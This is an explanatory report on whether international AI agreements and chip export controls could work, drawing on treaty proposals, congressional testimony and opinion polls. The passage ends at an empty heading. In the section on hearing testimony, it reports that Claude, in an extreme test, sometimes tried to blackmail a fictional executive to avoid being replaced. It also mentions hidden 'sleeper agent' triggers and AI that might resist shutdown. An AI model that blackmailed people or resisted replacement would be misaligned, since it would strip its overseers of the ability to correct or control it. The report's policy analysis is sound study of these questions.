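# Do policymakers and publics believe international AI agreements and compute controls can work, and what would change their minds?

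## What agreements and compute controls are, and what it means to call them feasible

Governments can limit the development of advanced AI through international agreements and compute controls. An international AI agreement is a commitment between states about that development, binding or not, and can be anything from a joint declaration to a treaty with inspections. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A compute control is any rule governing AI chips or their use. The two measures often go together because most proposals for a strict agreement would have the parties count and inspect chips.

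People can want such limits and still think they would fail, but opinion researchers have mostly asked whether people want them. To ask whether the limits would succeed, we first have to define success, and that requires a short description of the measures.

### Why compute is a candidate for control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. First, training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Third, officials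 can count chips and measure their speed. Fourth, very few firms make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Although chips can be counted, data on who owns them and where they are is incomplete. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the buildings it identified held only 15% of the total. Sastry and colleagues also list limits of their approach. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, some narrow but dangerous systems need little compute, and every control gives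 someone a reason to evade it.

### Kinds of compute control

An export limit bars the sale of chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States began imposing such limits on China in October 2022. A reporting duty requires companies to tell a government about their chips or training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, whose total measures the size of a training run). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

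The figure in that order is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more compute than that as having "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on their developers.

Location checks and caps are so far mainly proposals. Location verification uses technical means to check where a chip is, so that an exporting country could notice if it had gone to a barred buyer. Most of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. One draft treaty reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would prohibit runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Other proposals in the same review would start regulating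 at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest is a hundred thousand times smaller than the American reporting threshold, so two people who both favour "limits on compute" may have very different rules in mind.

### The range of agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten identify three components of an international AI agreement: rules that set out the parties' commitments, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms for checking compliance. Existing agreements on AI are strongest on rules. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles state shared aims but have no legal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how large a model anyone may train.

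Treaties with inspections exist only outside AI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this degree of voluntary submission to an international body unprecedented at the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a comparable treaty for AI. Superintelligence here means AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The parties would restrict frontier development and some research, verify one another's compliance, and put pressure on violators, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Because the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist, the proposal begins with transparency measures and builds up to it.

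*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international compute proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and notes that they depend on techniques, such as metering built into the chip, that are not yet good enough for the purpose. Someone judging a treaty with data centre inspections therefore has to forecast, and will lean on analogies, whereas someone judging export limits can look at several years of practice.

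### Four questions within feasibility

A feasibility belief is a person's estimate of whether a measure could be agreed, checked, enforced and effective. These are separate conditions, and an agreement has to meet all four.

*Would the states sign?* A limit on the most advanced AI would need, above all, the agreement of the United States and China. Each would weigh what it gains from the other's restraint against the freedom it gives up. Finke expects governments to prefer terms that leave them a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

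Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. For chips, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into monitoring the data centres that states have declared, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

*Would cheating be punished?* A violation may go unpunished even if everyone can see it. Finke describes a hopeful arrangement in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it. Under the more ordinary one he describes, a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, and he thinks a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

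*Would compliance reduce the danger?* States could comply fully with a treaty and still be little safer. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop AI from improving, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. A country outside the treaty might also catch up.

The same questions apply to a control that one government imposes alone, except that the first one changes. The country targeted by an export limit does not have to agree to it, but the government imposing the limit must be willing to adopt and keep it, and usually needs the cooperation of other countries where firms make chips or chipmaking equipment.

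### Two doubters with the same number

Suppose two people, Marta and Tom, consider a treaty between the United States and China that caps training runs. All the numbers below are invented. Each figure is conditional on the ones to its left. For example, the chance that cheating would be seen assumes that the states have signed.

| | States sign | Cheating is seen | Cheating is punished | Compliance reduces the danger | The treaty works |
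|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 20% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 12% |
| Tom | 90% | 20% | 85% | 80% | 12% |

Marta's estimate is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.122. Tom's is 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80, which is also 0.122. A pollster who asked only how likely the treaty was to work would get the same answer from both, even though Marta thinks the governments probably won't sign and Tom thinks they probably will sign and then cheat.

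Suppose both now read about a trial in which inspectors found nearly every data centre that a test team had tried to hide. Tom raises his figure for detection from 20% to 60%, which triples his overall estimate to 37%. Marta already expected inspections to succeed, so she leaves her figure at 90% and her overall estimate at 12%. Even if the trial had convinced her that detection was certain, her overall estimate would only have risen to 14%. A summit at which both presidents committed themselves to negotiate could instead raise Marta's figure for signature from 20% to 60%, and her overall estimate to 37%. Tom's estimate would not change, because he never doubted that the agreement would be signed.

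A researcher testing whether information changes minds can be misled by asking only one question. If half the sample were like Marta and half like Tom, news of the inspection trial would raise the average estimate from 12% to about 24%. The researcher would report a moderate effect on people in general, when the news had a large effect on half of them and none on the rest.

A third person could reach a low number without strongly doubting any step. Giving each of the four steps a 60% chance puts the total at 13%, because all four must happen. No single piece of evidence would change this estimate much. Raising detection from 60% to 90%, for example, would lift the total only to 19%.

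The example leaves out that doubts about signature and doubts about cheating can be linked. Marta ignores the trial because her doubt about signature has nothing to do with cheating; perhaps she believes that neither government will give up a military advantage on any terms. If she thought instead that governments would refuse to sign *because* they feared secret violations, better inspections would raise her first figure too. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this link mathematically for a pause in AI development. In the model, two rival countries can sustain a voluntary agreement only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. In his main example the pause can hold through month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, it could hold through month 31.8, and at double the cost it could not start.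 The months depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, but the link between signature and detection does not depend on the exact figures. It therefore helps to know why people doubt a step, as well as which step they doubt.

### What a feasibility belief is not

Several other attitudes resemble a feasibility belief and often stand in for it in discussions of polls.

Support means wanting a measure to be adopted, whatever its chances. A 2018 survey, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by the AI governance research centre GovAI, measured both support and beliefs about feasibility. To measure support, the researchers asked respondents whether they agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They also named particular problems, such as AI-assisted surveillance, and asked "how likely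 is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" This second question measures only part of a feasibility belief. It comes closest to measuring whether respondents think the two countries would sign an agreement, and a respondent could answer "very likely" while thinking that the resulting agreement would be impossible to check.

Priority is the importance a person gives to a goal. In an AP-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Americans rated the importance of government goals that included ensuring AI stays under human control and competing with China. A respondent could call both extremely important without indicating whether an agreement could achieve either.

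Trust in a government is also a separate matter. The Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in Xi Jinping to "do the right thing regarding world affairs", as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Do Americans trust China's Xi more than Donald Trump on global affairs?* (2026). Low trust may lower a person's estimate that China would comply, but it need not lower their estimate that an agreement would work, since inspections exist for parties that distrust each other. Gan notes that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies.

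A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe or want, such as a legislator's guess about what voters think of an AI treaty. It can also be about a rival government. A poll in NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), for example, included a question on whether China wants to be the dominant world leader. Second-order beliefs often influence people's estimates of whether an agreement will be signed, but they can be wrong even when those estimates are right.

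### Why wording matters

Much of the evidence about AI and China comes from forced choices, in which respondents must pick between safety and staying ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China. A majority had also supported keeping that lead when asked about it separately a year earlier. The two results are compatible because rating statements one at a time imposes no trade-off. In GovAI's survey, agreement with cooperating with China was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

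A forced choice between safety and a lead over China shows which goal people would give up. But respondents have to accept the premise that caution at home means falling behind abroad, which an agreement for both countries to slow down is meant to make false. Their answers also don't show how likely they think such an agreement is to work. Someone who picks the lead might gladly accept a treaty that could be checked, while someone who picks safety may think such a treaty hopeless and prefer restraint anyway.

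Support for a measure can also depend on the alternative offered, even when the measure's wording stays the same. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, reports a survey in which 57% of likely voters chose a ban on local data centres over data centres with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the same ban when the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

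A question about likelihood avoids the trade-off, but it must be worded just as carefully. If a pollster asks "Can the two countries cooperate?", each respondent is left to imagine a different agreement. Asking "Would a treaty work?" doesn't separate Marta's view from Tom's. To isolate Tom's doubt, a pollster would have to ask respondents to assume the treaty had been signed: "If the United States and China had signed a treaty limiting the size of training runs, and one of them secretly broke it, how likely is it that the other would find out within a year?"

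## Four views on whether they can work

Pollsters rarely ask such precise questions, but people who argue publicly about AI agreements and chip controls explain why they expect them to work or fail. Their reasons fall into four broad views, and some people hold two of them. Most are promoting a policy, so they mix estimates of what would work with statements of what they want.

### Rivals would refuse or cheat

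The case against relying on an agreement appears throughout *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The argument starts with what the winner would gain. Representative Ritchie Torres compared the race for superintelligence with the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and predicted that the first country to get there would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. On that premise, a government that kept to a limit while its rival secretly broke it would lose far more than a market, and no treaty sanction could compensate for the loss. Each side would therefore have strong reasons to cheat and to expect the other to do the same.

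Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to control the most important technologies and their supply chains, and has no interest in coexistence. He makes this case in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), a statement written for a Senate subcommittee. If America supplied advanced technology while China licensed exports of rare earths and magnets, he expects the bargain would last only until China could make all the technology itself. Chhabra is writing about trade, but anyone who shares his reading of Beijing would also expect it to sign an AI treaty only while it was behind and to leave once it had pulled ahead.

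Members of the committee also pointed to China's conduct. The chairman, John Moolenaar, listed theft of intellectual property, chip smuggling and aggressive subsidies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation, cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in a single year. The smugglers broke an American rule that China had never accepted, so their success is weaker evidence of how China would treat a commitment of its own. It is more persuasive to someone who already accepts the premise about aims.

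The last premise is that an agreement would bind an open society more tightly than a closed one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the hearing that Americans learn about dangerous behaviour in American models because companies test for it and publish the results. Anthropic, for example, had reported that its model Claude, in an extreme test, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. If a Chinese model behaved like that, Clark said, Americans would not find out. Even if Anthropic had the model, he thought one of its teams would need a month to search it for a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. Clark concluded that Washington should test models and tighten chip controls. A treaty sceptic could also conclude that American violations would become public but Chinese violations might not.

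Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, had a different reason for doubt. When Representative Seth Moulton asked him which norms an international agreement should contain, he answered that "we are so far from that at this point", because nobody knows how AI will develop. He had said earlier that export controls on nuclear technology worked fairly well for decades because governments had a well-defined set of materials and know-how to restrict, and very few people held it. Together, his remarks suggest that negotiators would struggle to write the rules, whatever either side intended. He also warned that the United States could lose the competition by slowing down out of fear.

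Refusing to sign an agreement and cheating on one are separate failures. People who think the prize is too large for either government to give up share Marta's doubt that they would sign. People who expect China to sign and then cheat share Tom's doubt that cheating would be detected, and may also doubt that it would be punished. Moulton shared the distrust of China but still wanted an agreement. He worried more about whether China would follow norms than about whether Americans would, and concluded that only something like the Geneva conventions had a chance of restraining China. He said the United States had "somehow" to get there, supporting an agreement without estimating its chances.

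### A verifiable agreement is possible if governments want one

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has worked on nuclear disarmament, sees no gain for any state in building superintelligent AI. A state can decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, he wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), but it would lose control of superintelligent AI along with everyone else, because the AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Since no government has an interest in that outcome, Browne argues, all of them should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. The Labour peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, accepts that a great power could hope for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, but says the same power would be embedding AI in its own armed forces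 and could lose control of them.

Beall offered the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a version of this case for people who distrust China and want America to win. He divided the competition into two races. The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he thinks the United States should pursue as hard as it can. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligence no matter who built it.

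Beall testified that if very powerful and uncontrollable AI appeared imminent, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing about reducing the risk, while still competing for economic and military supremacy and objecting to forced labour and human rights abuses. If the two sides could then work out suitable verification, there "could be room for a discussion" of guardrails on superintelligence. None of these steps requires either government to trust the other. Beall also wanted a classified government programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons, which would help officials judge whether it was time for talks. Asked for a red line, he named the point at which an AI system can build its own successors. He did not say how likely China was to accept any of this.

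Beall did not specify verification measures, but treaty drafters have tried to. They assume that frontier AI needs large amounts of specialised hardware, which inspectors can find and count. Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals use training compute as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Some add higher tiers. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model above 10^23 FLOP in one draft, or above 10^24 in another. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would let developers exceed its threshold under supervision. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. Some drafters would start with fewer parties. The campaign group PauseAI puts the United States and China first and the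 European Union next.

Two objections to this design come from within the same literature. The first is that as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted one of the treaties, would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revision every couple of months. The second is that inspectors cannot yet certify a model as safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its own tests cannot do this. Drafters respond by asking for other evidence as well, such as interviews with staff about safety practices, which nuclear inspectors already conduct. Miotti and Wasil would also put the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do in other dangerous industries.

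Finke uses the nuclear precedent to explain why a great power would let foreign inspectors in. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks beliefs that strong about the danger led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have found expensive or humiliating. He assumes that any states willing to negotiate a limit on AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His view depends heavily on this assumption, so it makes intrusive verification plausible only for governments that are already convinced of the danger.

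A well-designed exit could also make signing easier. Finke recommends that a cap on training compute run for a fixed period. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation that would later specify the conditions for developing AI safely. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. He chose this notice period to address the fear that a country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to match its members. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice as soon as the outsider began construction would be free of the cap before the outsider caught up.

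Hunt adds that governments have done comparable things before, citing the nuclear arms reductions of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. He also says that an agreement is necessary because the consequences of failure would be so grave, but that is a reason to want an agreement, not evidence that one is possible.

People who hold this view think the outcome depends mainly on detection. They think signing an agreement takes political will, which evidence of danger could create, and they expect that will to last only if each side can see what the other is doing.

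Some of the people building AI have made offers that depend on what others do. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange this themselves, and concluded that governments had to. An executive who makes such an offer but doubts that others will accept it acts, for now, just like one who opposes a pause, and the two would act differently only if the others agreed to stop. By November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also asking for legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Amodei's proposed principles included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

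### Chip controls can work without an agreement

Some argue that a government doesn't need its rival's consent if it controls something the rival depends on. Chhabra makes this case in most detail, starting with a comparison of resources. China has plenty of electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. It also has many AI researchers and a manufacturing base more than twice the size of America's. Chhabra judges that compute is the only requirement for frontier AI in which China lags meaningfully. Clark likewise told the House committee that "this all runs through compute."

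The gap must also be wide, and Chhabra argued in December 2025 that it was. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were made in roughly a hundred times the quantity. In April 2025, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that China was short of "key core technologies" and must face up to the gap. Chhabra read this as a rare admission of weakness.

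Chhabra expects the wide gap to last because of chipmaking equipment. Buyers can stockpile chips and smugglers can move them, but a full set of chipmaking equipment is much harder to hide and even harder to copy. Without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, China struggles to make advanced chips in volume. He calls this equipment the most durable leverage the United States has, but that leverage depends on a few allies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have all worked with Washington on controls, but he thinks they acted too slowly and left too many exceptions, and Chinese factories used the time to build up stocks.

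The remaining premise is that governments can close the loopholes. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips and make companies report diversion. Beall supported another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to stop Chinese firms from using the cloud to rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Clark wanted more technical staff at the Commerce Department, which designs and enforces the rules. Chhabra responds to those who say the existing controls leak by asking where China would be without them.

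Opponents of tight controls argue that selling chips to China would serve America better. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China, set out both sides in the wording of a survey. Supporters of exports say that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, giving the United States a strategic advantage. Opponents of exports reply that Beijing would never let an American company control that market. A compromise would sell China chips a year or two behind the best, so that American firms earned the revenue while the United States kept its lead. Critics of the compromise say that China would expand its AI faster and still race to replace American chips with its own.

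Even witnesses at the hearing who supported export controls saw limits to them. Mahnken, whose first job in defence was on export controls, called them extremely important but insufficient, because the Chinese would get better over time. Beall noted that chips kept reaching China for a long time after the 2022 controls because enforcement lagged behind the rules. He also said that when an American company publishes a powerful model openly, Chinese developers can get around the controls by downloading it and running it on chips they already own. Torres had heard complaints that the 2022 rules restricted computing power but allowed chips with very high memory bandwidth, and asked whether that was a fatal flaw. Clark did not say, and talked instead about the staff needed to write better rules.

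This view depends on the fourth question, whether the measure would reduce the danger, which for its holders is China catching up. Chhabra wants to keep China behind for as long as possible while American companies go on building more powerful systems. Clark thinks this also helps with safety. He calls winning "necessary, but not sufficient", since the United States must also test its own models carefully, but he believes Americans can manage accidents at home and not in China. In his view, an American lead would therefore keep the most dangerous systems where someone is watching them. Browne expects nobody, including American companies, to be able to control a superintelligence, so he would not say chip controls had worked if they preserved that lead, even if he agreed with Clark on every fact about chips.

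### Principles before binding rules

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office announced the appeal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and the MP Liam Byrne published a transcript of his evidence to a parliamentary committee the same day in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

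Burnham began with a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and the use of AI for public good. He called the principles the start of a conversation, meant to get governments and companies "talking the same language", and said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. Two months earlier, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he had told the United Nations that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it was close to the United States, had deep ties with the EU and worked with China.

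Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. His government will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes G20 members will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. Before then, the AI Security Institute will publish technical proposals and share its expertise with other countries. Agreed principles could give governments a common basis for later national rules, which matters most to developers that operate in many countries.

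Unlike Burnham, some researchers have said that a binding treaty is out of reach. Scholefield and colleagues describe researchers who think governments cannot create agreements or new institutions in the near future. These researchers point to geopolitical and economic competition, differences in approach between the United States, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify agreements. They would build on what exists, including the UN, the G7, standards bodies, the AI safety institutes and the international summits. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, two of these researchers, expect non-binding agreements, declarations and the spread of norms in the near future, and think these could make further steps possible.

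American policy lends some support to this caution. At the same UN meeting President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump was saying that he did not want an agreement, whatever its chances of working. For a British negotiator, his opposition also affects whether an agreement could work, because one without the United States would omit the country that leads in AI. More than 20 countries backed a separate initiative led by Norway and Finland, and LBC reports that a former minister criticised Burnham for staying out of it. The former minister attributed that decision partly to a wish to stay aligned with the United States, where British testers have special access to American models.

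Burnham is waiting for other governments, but an older and more technical reason for going slowly is the need to know more before setting rules. At the end of the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually. Heren, in *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*, reports his two reasons for waiting: legislation takes time, and a government must know exactly what it is legislating for, which requires evidence from testing. Clark similarly told Congress that it was too early to decide on mandatory outside checks for high-risk AI, because government and industry first had to design the tests and agree on them, ideally within a year.

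Some lawyers think an AI treaty could start modestly and still bind the states that sign it. In a framework convention, states sign a treaty with broad obligations and settle the details in later protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention of the 1990s. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend this form for AI. To keep the treaty from staying vague, they would list the intended protocols in the original text and set dates for negotiating them.

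People who favour principles first try to get governments to sign by asking less of them. They would leave detection and punishment for later, since a declaration contains little that inspectors could check. Burnham's third principle does provide for independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, but they would check how companies handle risk rather than tell one government whether another was keeping its commitments.

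### Where the views part

The disagreement about detection is partly about what inspectors would have to find. A treaty that capped the size of training runs could rely on large data centres being easy to spot. Beall's red line, AI that builds its own successors, concerns what the chips are doing, so an inspector could count them correctly and still miss a violation. Treaty drafters would send auditors into the laboratories to check. Those who expect cheating doubt that China would let them in, and can cite Clark's month-long search as a sign of how little a visit might reveal. Technical trials could settle some of this, but not whether China would admit auditors.

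The parties disagree about what Chinese leaders fear. Mahnken suspected that China was having no debate about AI risk comparable to the American one, and worried that its generals might trust AI to find them a winning plan. Representative Jill Tokuda asked the witnesses to consider whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone however careful the United States had been. If that can happen, China shares the interest that Browne describes, but a treaty depends on its leaders recognizing that interest, and they may not.

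Few people expect the hardware lead to last forever. Clark told Torres that China was "multiple years" from matching TSMC and ASML, and Chhabra wants to delay it for as long as possible, which implies that it will probably catch up. People disagree about how to use the time. Supporters of chip controls would use it to pull further ahead. Those who want an agreement have reason to negotiate before the lead ends, because inspectors can trace chips more easily while only a few firms make them, and China would have less to gain from a bargain once it had its own supply. Beall would both extend the lead and negotiate.

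Even people who want a treaty disagree about whether small steps lead to large ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins with transparency and plans the later stages in advance. Klein and Patrick hope that declarations will lead to larger steps, but they do not set out those steps in advance. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence domestically first and then gather a coalition, arguing that an institute that tests models only when companies agree cannot protect anyone from a system built elsewhere. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, warns that turning high-level principles into a detailed agreement will not be easy.

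Timing also matters in this last dispute. Clark told Congress in 2025 that he expected transformative AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. The Manchester summit will open on 27 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to put safeguards in place before then.

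## What citizens believe

Few citizens have heard any of these arguments in detail. Pollsters have often asked people whether they want AI limited, but only occasionally whether they think a limit would work. When pollsters have asked about feasibility, they have usually covered only one part of it, most often whether China can be trusted.

### Whether China would comply

In May 2024 the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates asked 2,000 registered American voters how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to "potential international agreements to put limits on the development of AI". *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project, reports that 74% had no trust, 14% had some, 4% had a great deal and 9% did not know. The project is an initiative of Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

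The wording may have raised the 74% somewhat. Voters could choose a great deal of trust, some trust or no trust, so those with only a little had to choose between some and none. If they saw the questions in the order the project presents them, they had also just read that slowing AI at home could make China the world leader.

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center got a similar result with a different question. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's March 2025 survey of 3,605 American adults, in which 13% trusted China to regulate the use of AI effectively and 76% did not. A government could regulate its own companies well and still break a promise to other governments, yet the two questions drew almost the same level of distrust. This suggests that many people answered both from their general opinion of China.

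Distrust varies more by age than by party. In the 2024 poll, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. The figure was 89% among baby boomers and older voters but 30% among Generation Z, the youngest voters, 49% of whom had at least some trust. Voters under 30 made up 15% of the sample, or about 300 people, so the Generation Z figures could easily be off by about six points, but that is far too little to explain the gap between the generations. In a Pew survey, younger adults were also more trusting of China as a regulator in 19 of 25 countries.

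Neither pollster mentioned inspections, so a voter who doesn't trust China might still expect inspectors to catch it cheating within weeks. The 74% figure therefore measures whether voters expect China to act in good faith, which matters most for an agreement without verification.

Many voters in the 2024 poll also wanted limits on AI despite this distrust. When first asked, 66% preferred policies that limit AI development, 19% preferred letting Americans develop it as quickly as possible, and 15% did not know. Since 74% had no trust in China to comply with an agreement, at least 40% of voters must have held both views. But the limits they were asked about would bind American developers, and a voter could want those whatever China did.

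### How likely cooperation seemed in 2018

The closest thing to a numerical estimate from the public comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Each respondent saw three of five AI problems and, for each one, chose a range for the probability that the United States and China can cooperate on it. The table groups the seven ranges into three, using the full results in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

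| Problem | Below 40% | 40–60% | Above 60% | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 32% | 26% | 28% | 13% |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | 37% | 24% | 25% | 14% |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 37% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| Supporting people who lose jobs to automation | 44% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Keeping AI surveillance from violating privacy | 45% | 22% | 18% | 15% |

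GovAI reported that, among respondents who gave an estimate, the average estimated chance of cooperation ranged from 40% on surveillance to 48% on safe and aligned AI. Individual estimates varied widely. On safe AI, roughly equal numbers thought cooperation likely and unlikely, and only 6% put the chance below 5%.

The same survey measured both support for cooperation and expectations of it, which few surveys do. About 500 respondents read only a short statement that an AI arms race was beginning, then answered whether they supported cooperating with China, for example on common safety standards. Just under half were in favour and 16% were against. But when asked about the chance of cooperating on safe AI, slightly more people put it below 40% than above 60%. Americans in 2018 were clearly more in favour of cooperation than confident it would happen, though the typical respondent was uncertain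 rather than expecting it to fail.

These results are dated, since the survey took place years before most people had used a chatbot. The word "can" also left respondents to decide whether to judge the two governments' ability or their willingness. Cooperation requires much less than a treaty, since two laboratories sharing safety research would count.

### Expecting AI to be built anyway

A more recent survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 whether "superhuman AI" would ever be developed. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Then 67% said that it would be developed, 23% that it would be prevented and 11% that they were not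 sure. The 23% includes both people who expected governments to prevent it and people who expected technical obstacles to do so, so fewer than 23% expected a successful ban.

Many of the same people wanted development to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Yet about half expected advanced AI to arrive "quickly with minimal safeguards". By the same arithmetic as before, at least 31% both supported the pause and expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually.

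Respondents could have given both answers for different reasons. Some may have expected a pause to work as intended and end with safe superhuman AI, so they would still say that the technology would be developed. Others may have expected development because they thought no government would try to stop it. They could still believe that an agreement would hold if governments signed one.

The survey also included a quiz on what AI can already do. Among the quarter of adults who scored highest, 77% expected superhuman AI to be developed and 15% expected it to be prevented. Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 54% and 31%. High scorers also supported regulation more strongly, so the gap between what people wanted and what they expected grew with quiz scores. The quiz may account for part of this, because many items gave points for saying that AI can do something, and people who think AI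 is already very capable will expect more of it.

Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern from tested knowledge. Among people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 36% thought superhuman AI would be prevented, compared with 20% of those who said they knew nothing. Whether informed people appear more doubtful therefore depends on whether a poll tests their knowledge or asks them to rate it.

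### What Americans want

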